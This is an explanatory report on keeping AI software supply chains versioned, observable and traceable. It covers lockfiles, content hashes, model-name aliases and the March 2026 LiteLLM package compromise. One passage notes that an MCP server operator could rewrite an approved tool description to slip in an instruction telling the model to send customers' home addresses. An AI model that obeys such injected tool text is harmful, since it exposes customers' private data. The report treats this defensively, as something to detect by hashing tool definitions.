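# Versioning, Observability and Traceability in AI Software Supply Chains

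## What an AI system is built from, and what it means to version, observe and trace it

An AI software supply chain consists of the models, data, programs and settings that an organisation assembles into a working AI system, together with the processes that produced them. Few organisations make every part themselves. A company that offers a chatbot may download one model from a developer, pay per request to use another, take its serving software from an open-source project, and create only the instructions and the search index itself. Each supplier changes its part on its own schedule, and a change in any part can alter the answers users receive.

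Versioning, observability and traceability help people keep control of such a system. Versioning lets an operator pin the system to a known set of parts and return to that set later. Observability lets the operator notice a change in behaviour and find the part that caused it. Traceability lets an operator or auditor follow a deployed model back to the data and earlier models used to make it, and follow any of those inputs forward to everything made from it.

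Some writers use "AI supply chain" to mean a network of organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 companies, laboratories, public bodies and other actors, using more than 13,000 public documents. Such a map can show that an application company relies on a model provider, but not which model file the company was running on the day a customer complained. Identifying the file requires a map whose nodes are artifacts, the stored objects that a system uses or produces, rather than organisations.

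### The parts of a deployed system

The central artifact is usually a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to work with one particular base checkpoint, so an organisation can specialise a large model without retraining all of it. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A search index stores the vectors of a document collection and finds the passages closest to a question. A prompt template is fixed text that the system fills in with the question and those passages. The template's standing instructions to the model make up the system prompt. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or rewrites unsuitable responses. A tool is an outside function, such as a database lookup, that the model can call by writing a structured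 request.

A model runs on an inference engine, software that loads the weights and carries out the calculations on the hardware. How the engine does the arithmetic can change the results slightly, even when the checkpoint stays the same. To save memory, operators often serve a quantized copy, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision. This copy can give different answers from the original and still have the same name. An assembly is the full set of artifact versions that run together as one deployed system.

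In an invented example, a policyholder asks an insurer's support assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the index returns the nearest passages from the policy documents. An open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, reads the passages and drafts a reply with the help of an adapter. If she asks about an existing claim, the model calls a tool to look up its status. A guardrail checks the reply before she sees it. The system also sends complaints to a hosted model, which sorts them for staff. Another organisation runs this model, and the insurer reaches it through a programming interface (API).

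| Part | Job in the assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint (open-weight) | Writes the replies | The insurer, which holds a downloaded copy |
| Adapter | Fits the replies to the insurer's products | The insurer, which trained it |
| Embedding model | Turns questions and policy documents into vectors | The insurer, which holds a downloaded copy |
| Search index | Finds relevant passages in the policy documents | The insurer, which rebuilds it as documents change |
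| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | The insurer's product staff |
| Guardrail | Stops replies that promise a payout | The insurer's compliance staff |
| Tool | Looks up the status of a claim | The team that runs the claims database |
| Inference engine | Runs the base checkpoint and adapter | The insurer, which installs open-source releases |
| Hosted model | Sorts complaints by type and urgency | The outside provider |

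### How ordinary software keeps track of its parts

Programmers developed tools for these needs long before language models. The simplest is the hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file. If one byte of the file changes, so does the string, so two parties can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file. Maintainers also label releases with version numbers, which they choose by convention to indicate whether a new release should work wherever the old one did.

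Most programs depend on other people's packages, which in turn depend on further packages, called transitive dependencies. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes how package managers handle them. A developer writes a specification that names the packages the project uses directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. The package manager picks exact versions of these packages and all their dependencies, downloads them and records its choices in a lockfile. In one JavaScript project examined in the paper, the specification asks for version 11.1.0 of a parser or any later compatible release. The lockfile records version 11.1.1, the address it came from and its hash. Fixing a component to one unchanging version in this way is called pinning.

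Build records describe how a finished file was made. The provenance format of the security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has fields for the type of build, its parameters, its dependencies and the system that ran it. A signed record of this kind is called an attestation. When parts of a conventional program do not fit together, the failure is often easy to notice because the program either fails to compile or stops with an error message that names the function where it broke.

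Projects use these tools unevenly. Of 4,859 active open-source projects that Gamage and colleagues checked, 81.4% had saved a lockfile with their code, but the share was 99.7% for Go projects and 0.9% for those using Gradle, a build tool for Java. Some package managers also do not strictly enforce the lockfile. When it conflicts with the specification, npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, silently selects new versions unless the developer runs a stricter command, whereas Python's Poetry stops with an error.

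Rebuilding published packages from their source is a harder test. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried it on 34,005 packages from four large public registries, using only information available to outsiders from the registry and the files linked to it. For npm packages without attestations, their system completed a rebuild in 50.9% of cases, and 52.9% of the completed rebuilds matched the published file apart from differences that do not affect the running code, so about 27% of that sample passed (50.9% × 52.9%). Rust packages did best, at about 65% by the same calculation. Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in each registry carried an attestation. In one failure, the maintainers of a Python package had built it with version 3.2.3 of a code generator but had not pinned that version, so the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different code.

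Software builds are much more reproducible when the package manager requires inputs to be recorded, as Nix does. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports rebuilding 709,816 packages from 17 revisions of Nix's main collection. The share of bit-for-bit identical rebuilds rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023. Ordinary software is therefore a fair benchmark for AI systems only if one remembers that its best results come from particular ecosystems with strict practices.

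### A framework for AI systems

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, April 2026) argues that these mechanisms do not carry over to AI unchanged. It divides the supply chain into four layers. Data acquisition collects and prepares datasets and the documents used in search indexes. Model training produces checkpoints and adapters. Model inference combines these with prompts, indexes, tools and guardrails, and runs the resulting system. The fourth layer is a substrate shared by the other three, made up of packaged software environments, deployment and monitoring systems, operating systems, and drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most models run. An update to a GPU driver can therefore affect both training and inference.

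The framework also separates symbolic artifacts from trained ones. Symbolic artifacts, such as code and configuration files, are written by people and readable by others. Trained artifacts get their behaviour from a partly random optimisation process. This difference affects how well an engineer can predict the effect of a change. An engineer can compare two versions of a configuration file line by line and form a reasonable idea of what the edit will do. Comparing two checkpoints produces a long list of changed numbers, from which the engineer can't tell whether the new model will still follow the old prompt.

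Cesarano and Monperrus define versioning as the ability to pin a system to a coherent, reproducible assembly whose parts have declared and enforced compatibility, so that an operator can identify, rebuild and restore any past configuration. This requires both saved copies and a way to reject incompatible combinations, because AI systems have many behavioural couplings, which are pairs of components that work correctly only in matching versions. They define observability as the ability to see changes in behaviour in the system's logs and measurements and to attribute each change to the specific artifact whose version changed. Traceability is the ability to list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any artifact. They add a fourth property, verifiability, which means that anyone who receives an artifact can independently establish that it is what its producer claims.

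Even conventional software does not fully meet these demanding standards. A lockfile fixes versions, but the version numbers in it only indicate intended compatibility and do not guarantee it.

Much of the diagnosis also predates the current generation of models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* how machine learning entangles the parts of a system. If the distribution of one input shifts, the model may use all its other inputs differently. They summarized this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even an unannounced correction to a badly calibrated input can degrade a model's performance if the model has adapted to the error. They recommended freezing a versioned copy of an unstable input until someone had vetted the update, but warned that frozen copies go stale and cost money to maintain.

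Sculley and colleagues also named the problem of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its operators' knowledge. Suppose the insurer's finance department starts counting the complaint labels for a monthly report. A harmless-looking change to the labels can then corrupt the report, and nobody who edits the assistant has any reason to check. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this work as a precursor and add a wider setting, in which models descend from other models and many of the parts belong to outside organisations.

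Their sharpest contrast is that AI supply chains fail silently, whereas ordinary ones fail loudly. If the insurer uses a new embedding model with an old index, the assistant may keep producing fluent replies from less relevant passages, with no error or slowdown. A case from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, supports the claim about AI supply chains but complicates the one about ordinary supply chains. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes, all outside the underlying model service. On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On April 16, it added a line to the system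 prompt that limited the length of replies. The changes reached different users at different times, and staff at first had trouble telling their effect from normal variation in feedback.

None of the three changes touched a trained artifact. The March 26 change introduced a bug that passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests and took more than a week to track down. Whether a failure is loud or silent therefore seems to depend less on whether the changed part is symbolic or trained than on whether its effects reach the user through a model.

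AI systems raise real difficulties in tracing ancestry, but conventional software also has files derived from several parents. Most programs combine many packages, which is why SLSA's build record contains a list of dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore less convincing when they write that each derived file in conventional software has a single parent, so that its history forms a simple tree.

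Some practitioners see less of a break with the past. In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025) presents Google's view that AI development is similar enough to ordinary software development for existing security measures to "readily adapt". But he also lists differences: tools for versioning datasets are less mature than those for code, nobody can review a model's weights by reading them, and developers often train models in improvised steps that no central configuration records. The two positions differ mostly in emphasis. Hashes and signatures work on a weights file as well as on any other file, but models have no ready equivalent of a version number from which the insurer could tell that a new checkpoint is safe to swap in.

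### How large the supply chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the roles an AI system needs to fill, such as a training scheduler or a vector store, and used a language model to help propose candidates for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed that someone used it in production. They then fixed each project to a released version and ran the package managers for its language to find its dependencies.

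The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, 51 million of them in the shared substrate. The transitive packages add 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. An operator who adopts the stack therefore takes on nearly four lines of code that nobody on the team selected for each line the team chose.

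Cesarano and Monperrus chose the stack to be representative, with at least one project in every role, so the totals describe a constructed example rather than an average over real deployments. The insurer would use only some of the stack. For projects in C and C++, the count includes only direct dependencies. It also omits links that arise when a program runs, such as its reliance on a GPU driver. Most importantly, it covers no models or data. Lockfiles already handle the packages it does cover, so the measurement shows how much software an AI system depends on but gives no direct evidence about the gaps that the framework is meant to expose.

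For *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), Ma, Quan and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, datasets and demonstration programs, and tried to identify the software libraries, models and datasets each one used. Libraries were easy to find because applications list them in a standard file. Models were harder to find, since only about half of the applications (2,008) named the ones they used. Just 308 directly mentioned a dataset. For the rest, the researchers had a language model identify datasets from the descriptions of the associated models, then checked its answers by hand.

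The collection contains 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 libraries. Only 2,975 of the models appear in the applications themselves. The others came from following fine-tuning links in both directions, so they include both ancestors of the models in use and models derived from them. The low rate of dataset disclosure is more relevant to tracing a system than these counts, although demonstration programs on a sharing site may have worse documentation than an insurer's production system.

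### Why the properties depend on one another

Suppose the insurer's staff rebuild the index with a new embedding model, tighten the guardrail and edit the system prompt within a fortnight, and replies about water damage then get worse. If each artifact had a fixed version, and the log listed the versions behind every reply, the staff could compare replies from before and after each change. They could also rerun the same questions with one old part restored at a time. But if the engineer who rebuilt the index saved it over the old file under the same name, the log would use one label for two different indexes. No later analysis of the log could attribute the decline to the index, because nobody recorded that it had changed, and the old version would no longer exist to test.

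Traceability also depends on versioning. To trace a wrong answer back to a fault in the training data, an auditor must know which checkpoint and adapter produced the answer, and which dataset versions each was trained on. A record that the adapter was trained on the "customer letters" folder is of little use if staff have since added and deleted letters there.

With versioning alone, the insurer could restore last month's assembly in full from a complete archive, but it would lose every good change along with the bad one and would not learn which part was at fault. Observability narrows the search to one part, such as a new release of the base checkpoint. The insurer must then trace that release's ancestry to learn whether its developer changed the training data, merged in another model or did something else, and whether the insurer's other systems have inherited the same fault.

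## Pinning the parts you hold yourself

The insurer can pin any part it holds a copy of, which is everything in its assistant except the hosted model that sorts complaints. For each part, its staff have to keep the exact version they tested and record it under a name that nobody can later reassign. Tools for this exist for every kind of artifact, but each tool handles only one kind, so an operator can pin every part correctly and still assemble parts that are incompatible.

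### Labels and hashes

Most artifacts have a readable label, such as a version number, a branch name or the word "latest". Whoever controls the storage can often move the label to a different file. A content hash is computed from the file itself, so anyone can detect a substitution by recomputing it. The usual choice is SHA-256, which produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same hash. The insurer's staff compute and store the hash when they test a file. The deployment script recomputes it before loading the file and stops if the two hashes differ.

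*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, includes the use of movable model names, whether the model comes from a hub, a local runtime or an API. It recommends specifying a fixed version, recording it with the other details of each run, and changing it only through a controlled update.

Computing a hash takes only minutes, even for a very large weights file. Storing the file is more expensive, but if nobody kept a copy, the hash can identify the missing version but not restore it. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the staff recorded, so a file that was faulty or malicious when they recorded it will pass every later check.

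### Weights and datasets

Hubs such as Hugging Face keep each model in a repository with a history of commits, each a saved state of the whole repository identified by a hash. A script that asks for a model by name alone gets whatever the main branch holds that day. Adding the commit hash pins the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the tokenizer's vocabulary must stay aligned with the checkpoint, which is a good reason to pin the repository as well as the weights file. The weights file also needs its own hash, because the insurer will copy it into its own storage, where the hub's commit history no longer protects it.

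*CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), an evaluation of a model that grades other models' answers, loads its local models and datasets by revision hash and publishes the hashes. For a comparison model that it reached through Amazon's Bedrock service, it could publish only the model's name, the settings and the dates of access.

A local copy and a commit hash also protect against a change of owner. A model's address on a hub consists of an account name and a model name. If a developer deletes its account and the hub lets a stranger register the name, the stranger can put a different model at the old address. A script that specifies only the address will then download the stranger's files. If the script also specifies the old commit, the download will fail because the new repository does not contain that commit, and the insurer can keep using its local copy.

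Names are also unreliable inside an organisation, because a quantized copy often keeps the original's name. Suppose the insurer tests a full-precision checkpoint, and an engineer then saves memory by serving a 4-bit copy from a folder with the same name. The logs will show the name of the tested model, even though nobody tested the copy being served. The record should therefore contain the hash of the file that the inference engine loads, along with the checkpoint and settings that produced it. If the engine quantizes the weights while loading them, the staff have to pin the original file, the settings and the engine version together.

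Services that route requests to several hosts create the same ambiguity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that one model name can lead to several providers, each using a different quantization, so pinning the model without pinning the provider does not fix which quantization is used.

Datasets are harder to pin because they often consist of thousands of files that people keep editing, like the customer letters the insurer used to train its adapter. DVC and lakeFS are version control tools for data. DVC keeps a small text file containing the data's hash beside the program code and stores the data separately. lakeFS adds branches and commits to a whole data store. With either tool, a training run can refer to one snapshot while staff keep editing the files. Cesarano and Monperrus count both commits and tags in such tools as immutable references. A commit is safer where the tool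 relies on Git, the standard version control system for code, because anyone with write access to a Git repository can move a tag.

Data from an outside supplier needs a snapshot on arrival, because the supplier may change its cleaning rules without announcing a new version. Keeping every snapshot takes space and, with customer letters, can conflict with privacy duties. If the insurer has to erase a customer's letter, it must also remove the letter from old snapshots, and can then no longer rebuild the exact dataset.

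### Packages and containers

For software packages, the pin is a lockfile with hashes. *Incident Report* (2026), from the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main public registry, warns that `pip freeze` does not produce one, because it lists packages and versions without hashes. The commands `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` do. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends installing with pip's `--require-hashes` option, which makes pip refuse any file whose hash is not listed.

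The hashes are necessary because a version number on PyPI has not always meant a fixed set of files. A release can contain separate files for different operating systems and Python versions, and until July 2026 a maintainer could add files to a release of any age. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a poisoned file to a version that people had trusted for years. In the developers' discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, one participant called this a "mutable reference" and noted that not all users have hashes or lockfiles. PyPI closed most of the gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the gap (quoted in Willison, 2026). A release can still gain files in its first two weeks, so a hash is still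 a stronger pin than a version number.

A container image bundles a program with its packages, system libraries and GPU toolkit. Its tag can be moved to a different image, but its digest is a hash of all its contents, so it identifies that exact image. The difference matters most for shared base images. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that when NVIDIA patches one of its public images, the update changes the environment of every training job and serving system that inherits from it. An operator who pins the digest avoids unexpected changes but also stops receiving security fixes, so someone has to review and adopt new digests regularly. Operators should keep the finished image as well as the recipe for building it, because rebuilding it later may install newer packages.

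A digest fixes an image's contents but doesn't show what they are. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an image may combine several earlier images and packages from several ecosystems, with no single file listing all its contents. The image also excludes the GPU driver, which is part of the host machine, so the record needs a separate line for the driver version.

### Prompts, indexes and tools

Prompts and guardrail rules are short texts, so saving every version takes very little storage. They can be kept in the code repository or in a prompt registry, a separate store with its own version numbers. In the repository, each edit gets a commit hash and the same review as a change to the program, but product staff may have to wait for engineers. A registry lets product staff publish edits directly. Registries often let users attach a label such as "production" to any version. The deployment script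 should then look up the label once and record the version and hash it points to.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, studied how people manage such texts in 10,008 public code repositories. The repositories contained 6,145 instruction files for coding agents, and 58% of these files had a single commit. The median agent file was only four months old, compared with 17 months for the files that automate builds and tests. Adjusted for age, the agent files had 0.4 commits a month and the automation files 0.6, a much smaller gap than in the raw commit counts. A file with one commit is also well pinned if nobody has needed to change it.

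The study's main result is that 10.1% of configuration files were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. This is weaker evidence about agent instructions than it appears, because only 6,145 of the roughly 30,581 files sampled were agent files. The other 24,436, about four fifths of the sample, were automation files unrelated to agents.

Madatha's tool also uses Jaccard similarity to measure how far a prompt has moved from an approved version. This is the number of distinct words that the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in either. The tool reports a notable change when the similarity falls below 0.80. If someone adds "not" to a prompt with 100 distinct words that didn't already include it, the similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, so the tool doesn't report a notable change even though the edit could reverse an instruction. A hash detects any edit but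 doesn't show how important it is, so a person still has to read the difference.

A search index needs a point-in-time snapshot because the insurer constantly updates its policy documents, and the hash of a live index would soon be out of date. The staff can copy the vectors, passages and settings every night, hash the copy and serve from it until the next one. The assistant may then quote yesterday's policy wording for several hours after a change. Keeping only the documents and build settings takes less space, but a rollback then has to wait for a rebuild, and the rebuilt index may differ from the original because some index-building methods involve random choices.

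A tool definition contains the tool's name, a description of what it does and the inputs it accepts. The model reads this text when deciding whether and how to call the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a separate server supplies the definition. The server's operator can rewrite the description after the insurer has approved it, for example by adding an instruction to include the customer's home address in every request. To catch such changes, the insurer can hash the definition at approval and again at each connection, and block the tool if the hashes differ.

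*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes one such tool, MCPShield, which stores hashes of MCP server configurations in a file called `mcp.lock.json`. Such a file protects only what goes into the hash. If the configuration contains only the server's address and start-up command, its hash will stay the same when the server returns a new description. Even a hash of the description does not cover the code behind it, so the team that runs the insurer's claims database could change the meaning of a status code without changing that hash.

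### Parts that work only in matching versions

Pinning also doesn't stop an engineer from combining a new part with an old one that is no longer compatible. Cesarano and Monperrus give three examples of behavioural couplings that no package manager checks: an adapter and its base checkpoint, an index and its embedding model, and a prompt and its output format. In each case, the mismatched system keeps running because the operation that joins the two parts is still valid.

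LoRA, a common way to train adapters, leaves a weight matrix *W* of the base model unchanged and learns two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. The engine then calculates with *W* + *BA*. *BA* is trained to adjust that particular *W*. If the developer releases a revised checkpoint with a matrix *W′* of the same shape, the engine can still compute *W′* + *BA*, although nobody trained or tested that sum. The result may be almost as good as before or much worse. The engine raises an error only if the shapes do not match, as when the new model is larger.

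The index fails in a similar way, because it compares passage vectors from the old embedding model with a question vector from the new one. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the old model uses the first for water damage and the second for cars. The passage on burst pipes is (0.9, 0.1) and the passage on windscreens is (0.1, 0.9). The new model reverses the two numbers, so a question about a burst pipe becomes (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives the burst-pipe passage a score of 0.18 and the windscreen passage 0.82, so the index returns the windscreen passage and the base model writes a fluent reply from it. Real embedding models differ in less tidy ways, but any two whose vectors have the same number of dimensions will still produce a full set of scores and a top result.

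The third coupling depends on how people write the surrounding code. Suppose the insurer's prompt tells the model to end each draft with the line "PAYOUT: yes" or "PAYOUT: no", and the guardrail blocks drafts that contain "PAYOUT: yes". A new checkpoint starts writing "Payout: **Yes**". The guardrail finds no exact match and lets the promise through. A stricter guardrail that blocked every draft without one of the two expected lines would have made the fault obvious within minutes, but it would also have withheld some harmless replies.

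### A lockfile for the assistant

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole assembly that lists hashes and snapshots and also declares which parts depend on which. For the insurer's assistant it could look like this, with the hashes cut to four digits:

```yaml
assembly: policy-assistant-41
artifacts:
  base:       {commit: 4c1e, sha256: 91ab}
  adapter:    {sha256: 2f70, training_data: d5c8}
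  embedder:   {commit: 08fb, sha256: a3d9}
  index:      {snapshot: 2026-11-01T02:00Z, sha256: 77c4}
  prompt:     {commit: e08b, sha256: 5d12}
  guardrail:  {commit: e08b, sha256: 3b66}
  claim_tool: {definition_sha256: 19e7}
  container:  {digest: c6f2, package_lock: 8a03}
  complaints: {hosted_model: name-only}
couplings:
  - {part: adapter, needs: base,     sha256: 91ab}
  - {part: index,   needs: embedder, sha256: a3d9}
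  - {part: prompt,  needs: base,     sha256: 91ab, format_test: f410}
```

Before each deployment, a checker goes through the couplings. For each one it looks up the current hash of the part under `needs` and compares it with the hash in the coupling. Suppose an engineer replaces the embedding model with a newer one, whose hash is b81e, and leaves the index alone. The checker prints:

```
adapter -> base      needs 91ab, found 91ab   ok
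index   -> embedder  needs a3d9, found b81e   REJECTED
prompt  -> base      needs 91ab, found 91ab   ok
Not deployed: rebuild index with b81e or restore a3d9.
```

The check is only as reliable as the process that fills in the couplings. If the engineer writes those lines by hand, changing a3d9 to b81e will make the check pass even though the old index is still in place. The program that builds the index should write the line, recording the hash of the embedding model it just used.

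An exact hash suits the first two pairs better than the third. A new base checkpoint needs a new adapter, or at least a fresh test of the old one, but it may still follow the old prompt, and comparing hashes cannot show whether it does. The lockfile therefore also names a format test, which is a fixed set of questions on which this prompt and checkpoint produced the expected lines. When the checkpoint changes, the staff rerun the test and update the coupling if the new checkpoint passes. The test covers only those questions, so it gives weaker assurance than a hash match.

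The checker also cannot catch a coupling that nobody declared. Suppose the assistant discards passages with a similarity score below 0.7, a threshold that the staff tuned to the old embedding model. After the engineer rebuilds the index, every line passes, but the new model may give good passages lower scores, causing the assistant to discard them. The staff could add the threshold to the list once they knew about the coupling.

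### Working lockfiles and their tests

Several people have built lockfiles for parts of an AI system. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify covers agent skills, third-party extensions that give an agent instructions or code for a task. Skill authors declare which versions of other skills their skill needs and which it conflicts with. The tool turns these declarations into a logical formula and searches for a set of versions that satisfies them all without exceeding the permissions the operator allows. It then writes the chosen versions and their SHA-256 hashes to `skill-lock.json`.

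Bhardwaj generated the lockfile twice for each of 10 configurations, which had between 3 and 50 skills, and the two files were byte-identical every time. A reviewer who sees a difference between two lockfiles can therefore attribute it to the skills or the settings. The test shows only that the generator is consistent, not that the locked agent behaves consistently. The format also includes a generation time, which the tool would have to hold constant for files generated at different times to match.

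SkillFortify is the closest of these designs to a checker for couplings. It takes a median of 27 milliseconds to choose versions for an artificial set of 1,000 skills, so computing time is no obstacle to checking an assembly with a dozen parts. But it does not pin the agent's model, search indexes or datasets, and it enforces only what skill authors declare.

Madatha's tool, Rel(AI)Build, applies the same idea to the instruction files of coding agents. A registry stores a SHA-256 hash for every file, and the installer stops if a downloaded file does not match. A lockfile in each project lists the installed files and includes a keyed checksum that reveals later edits. In 10 trials, Madatha altered files after the registry had recorded their hashes, and the installer stopped every time. Madatha acknowledges that this confirms only that "a hash check detects a changed hash".

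The paper also describes the tool's limits. By default, any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge the checksum, so the lockfile protects better against accidents than against intruders. It does not protect a developer who opens someone else's repository containing hostile instructions, and it does not cover the model provider's systems. The tool also keeps a log of changes that Madatha calls hash-chained, but the published checking routine compares each line only with its own hash, so it would not detect the deletion of a whole line.

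Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a lockfile in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of whether language models notice missing information in AI-written clinical notes. Every model call behind their results goes through one function, which looks up a role, such as "judge-primary", in `models.lock.json` and stops if the role is missing. Each entry gives the provider's name for the model, the routing instructions and the price on the day the model was pinned. Separate records for each run contain hashes of the prompts and datasets.

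This design prevents a forgotten script from quietly using another model, but it pins the names of models on other companies' servers and contains no hashes of weights. Fox and colleagues disclose that the file omits an embedding model and a text-to-speech model. The entry for one open-weight model, which they used in a single run, does not restrict the provider, so the routing service could choose the host. An insurer could combine features of all three designs, but it would still need to add the declaration tying its index to its embedding model.

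### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, an attack on LiteLLM tested how well people had pinned their packages. LiteLLM is an open-source library for sending requests to many model providers through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold valuable access keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 soon after. Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's team, which first reported the problem to PyPI, published its own account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

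LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the package's normal total of roughly 1,700. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version without a pin. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every download was an ordinary installation and that traffic that morning was average.

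LiteLLM had itself failed to pin a dependency. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that its build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing the version. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read the release credentials, which every build step could access. The attackers then appear to have bypassed the build system and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean. This account does not support Cesarano and Monperrus's description of the case as one in which a legitimate build system produced malicious packages with valid signatures.

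Whether an installation received the malicious code depended mainly on how its owner had specified the package:

| Installation during the exposure | Malicious code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From a hashed lockfile made before March 24 | No | The installer accepted only the older file |
| From an older version number without a hash | No | The attackers used new version numbers and left old releases alone |
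| LiteLLM's official Docker image | No | Its build used pinned dependencies |
| `pip install litellm` with no version | Yes | The installer chose the newest release |
| Through another package that needed LiteLLM, with no lockfile | Yes | Nobody had pinned the indirect dependency |
| From a hashed lockfile created or refreshed that morning | Yes, if it selected a bad release | The lockfile recorded the malicious file's hash |

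A hashed lockfile from the day before would have protected the installations in the fourth and fifth rows. In the last row, the hash check correctly confirmed that the machine had received the file its owner had pinned. *Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) makes the same point about the attack, that pinning makes installations reproducible but doesn't make them secure if the pinned version is compromised.

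A "cooldown" would have helped those users. This setting, which PyPI recommends, makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. Both bad versions were gone from the registry within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out of a new lockfile too. It also delays urgent security fixes, so two popular update services, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for those fixes by default. A cooldown depends on other people examining new releases in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

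A lockfile still makes the damage easier to trace, even if it pinned the bad release. The insurer could search its saved lockfiles for the two version numbers and list the systems whose passwords and keys it had to replace. Users without such records had to work out what they had installed, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them search old build logs. It also published SHA-256 hashes for the earlier releases it had compared with its source code, so that users could pin a known clean file.

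## Relying on a model that someone else serves

The insurer's lockfile contains a hash for every part except the complaint sorter, which it identifies only by the provider's name for the model. The provider holds the weights, so the insurer can't hash them, keep a copy or restore a withdrawn version. The insurer can still pin the model name it requests, the prompt, the settings and the client library that sends the request. The provider decides which weights the name refers to, what software runs them, which filters apply to the request and the reply, and when the name stops working.

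Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that API providers can unilaterally change the model they serve. Nothing technical prevents this, and a customer has few ways to prove which model produced a reply. But the large providers publish rules about when they will change or withdraw a model, and these differ enough to affect which model name a customer should use.

### What a model name promises

A snapshot is a name meant to always refer to the same model, and an alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer model. Customers used to be able to tell them apart by the date. For one Anthropic model, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is the snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. Names in the next generation have no dates, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has the same form as the earlier alias. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic calls it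 a "common misconception" that such names move to newer versions, and promises not to update the weights or configuration behind them.

OpenAI has mostly paired an undated alias with dated snapshots. In January 2026, it moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` from an October snapshot to a December one and gave the older snapshot's name for anyone who still needed it, according to its *Changelog*. Its `chat-latest` alias follows the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production. It is less clear whether a newer model follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version", but it lists only the name `gpt-6-astra` and does not say whether OpenAI could later move that name to another version.

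Google distinguishes stable, preview, latest and experimental names. It recommends stable names for most production systems, but says only that these models "usually don't change". Google points names ending in `latest` to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that update automatically to the latest stable model, but its table lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the alias and the stable version, so the name doesn't distinguish the two.

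Even a fixed model name pins down less of the system than a container's hash does. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into text, can all change while the name and weights stay the same. It describes the effects as occasional and minor. OpenAI has recorded several changes of this kind. In February 2026 it made two models about 40% faster without changing their weights. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how they processed images, kept their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the insurer had tested one of these models on photographed letters on September 24, its results would have been out of date the next day.

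The interface to a model also has versions. Anthropic's *Release notes* record a new API version on October 21, 2026, along with client libraries that use it by default. This version rejects any request that sets `temperature`, which controls how random the output is. An engineer who upgrades the library could therefore break a working request without changing the model name. The request at least fails with an error, and pinning the library version in the package lockfile prevents an unintended upgrade.

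### How much warning customers get

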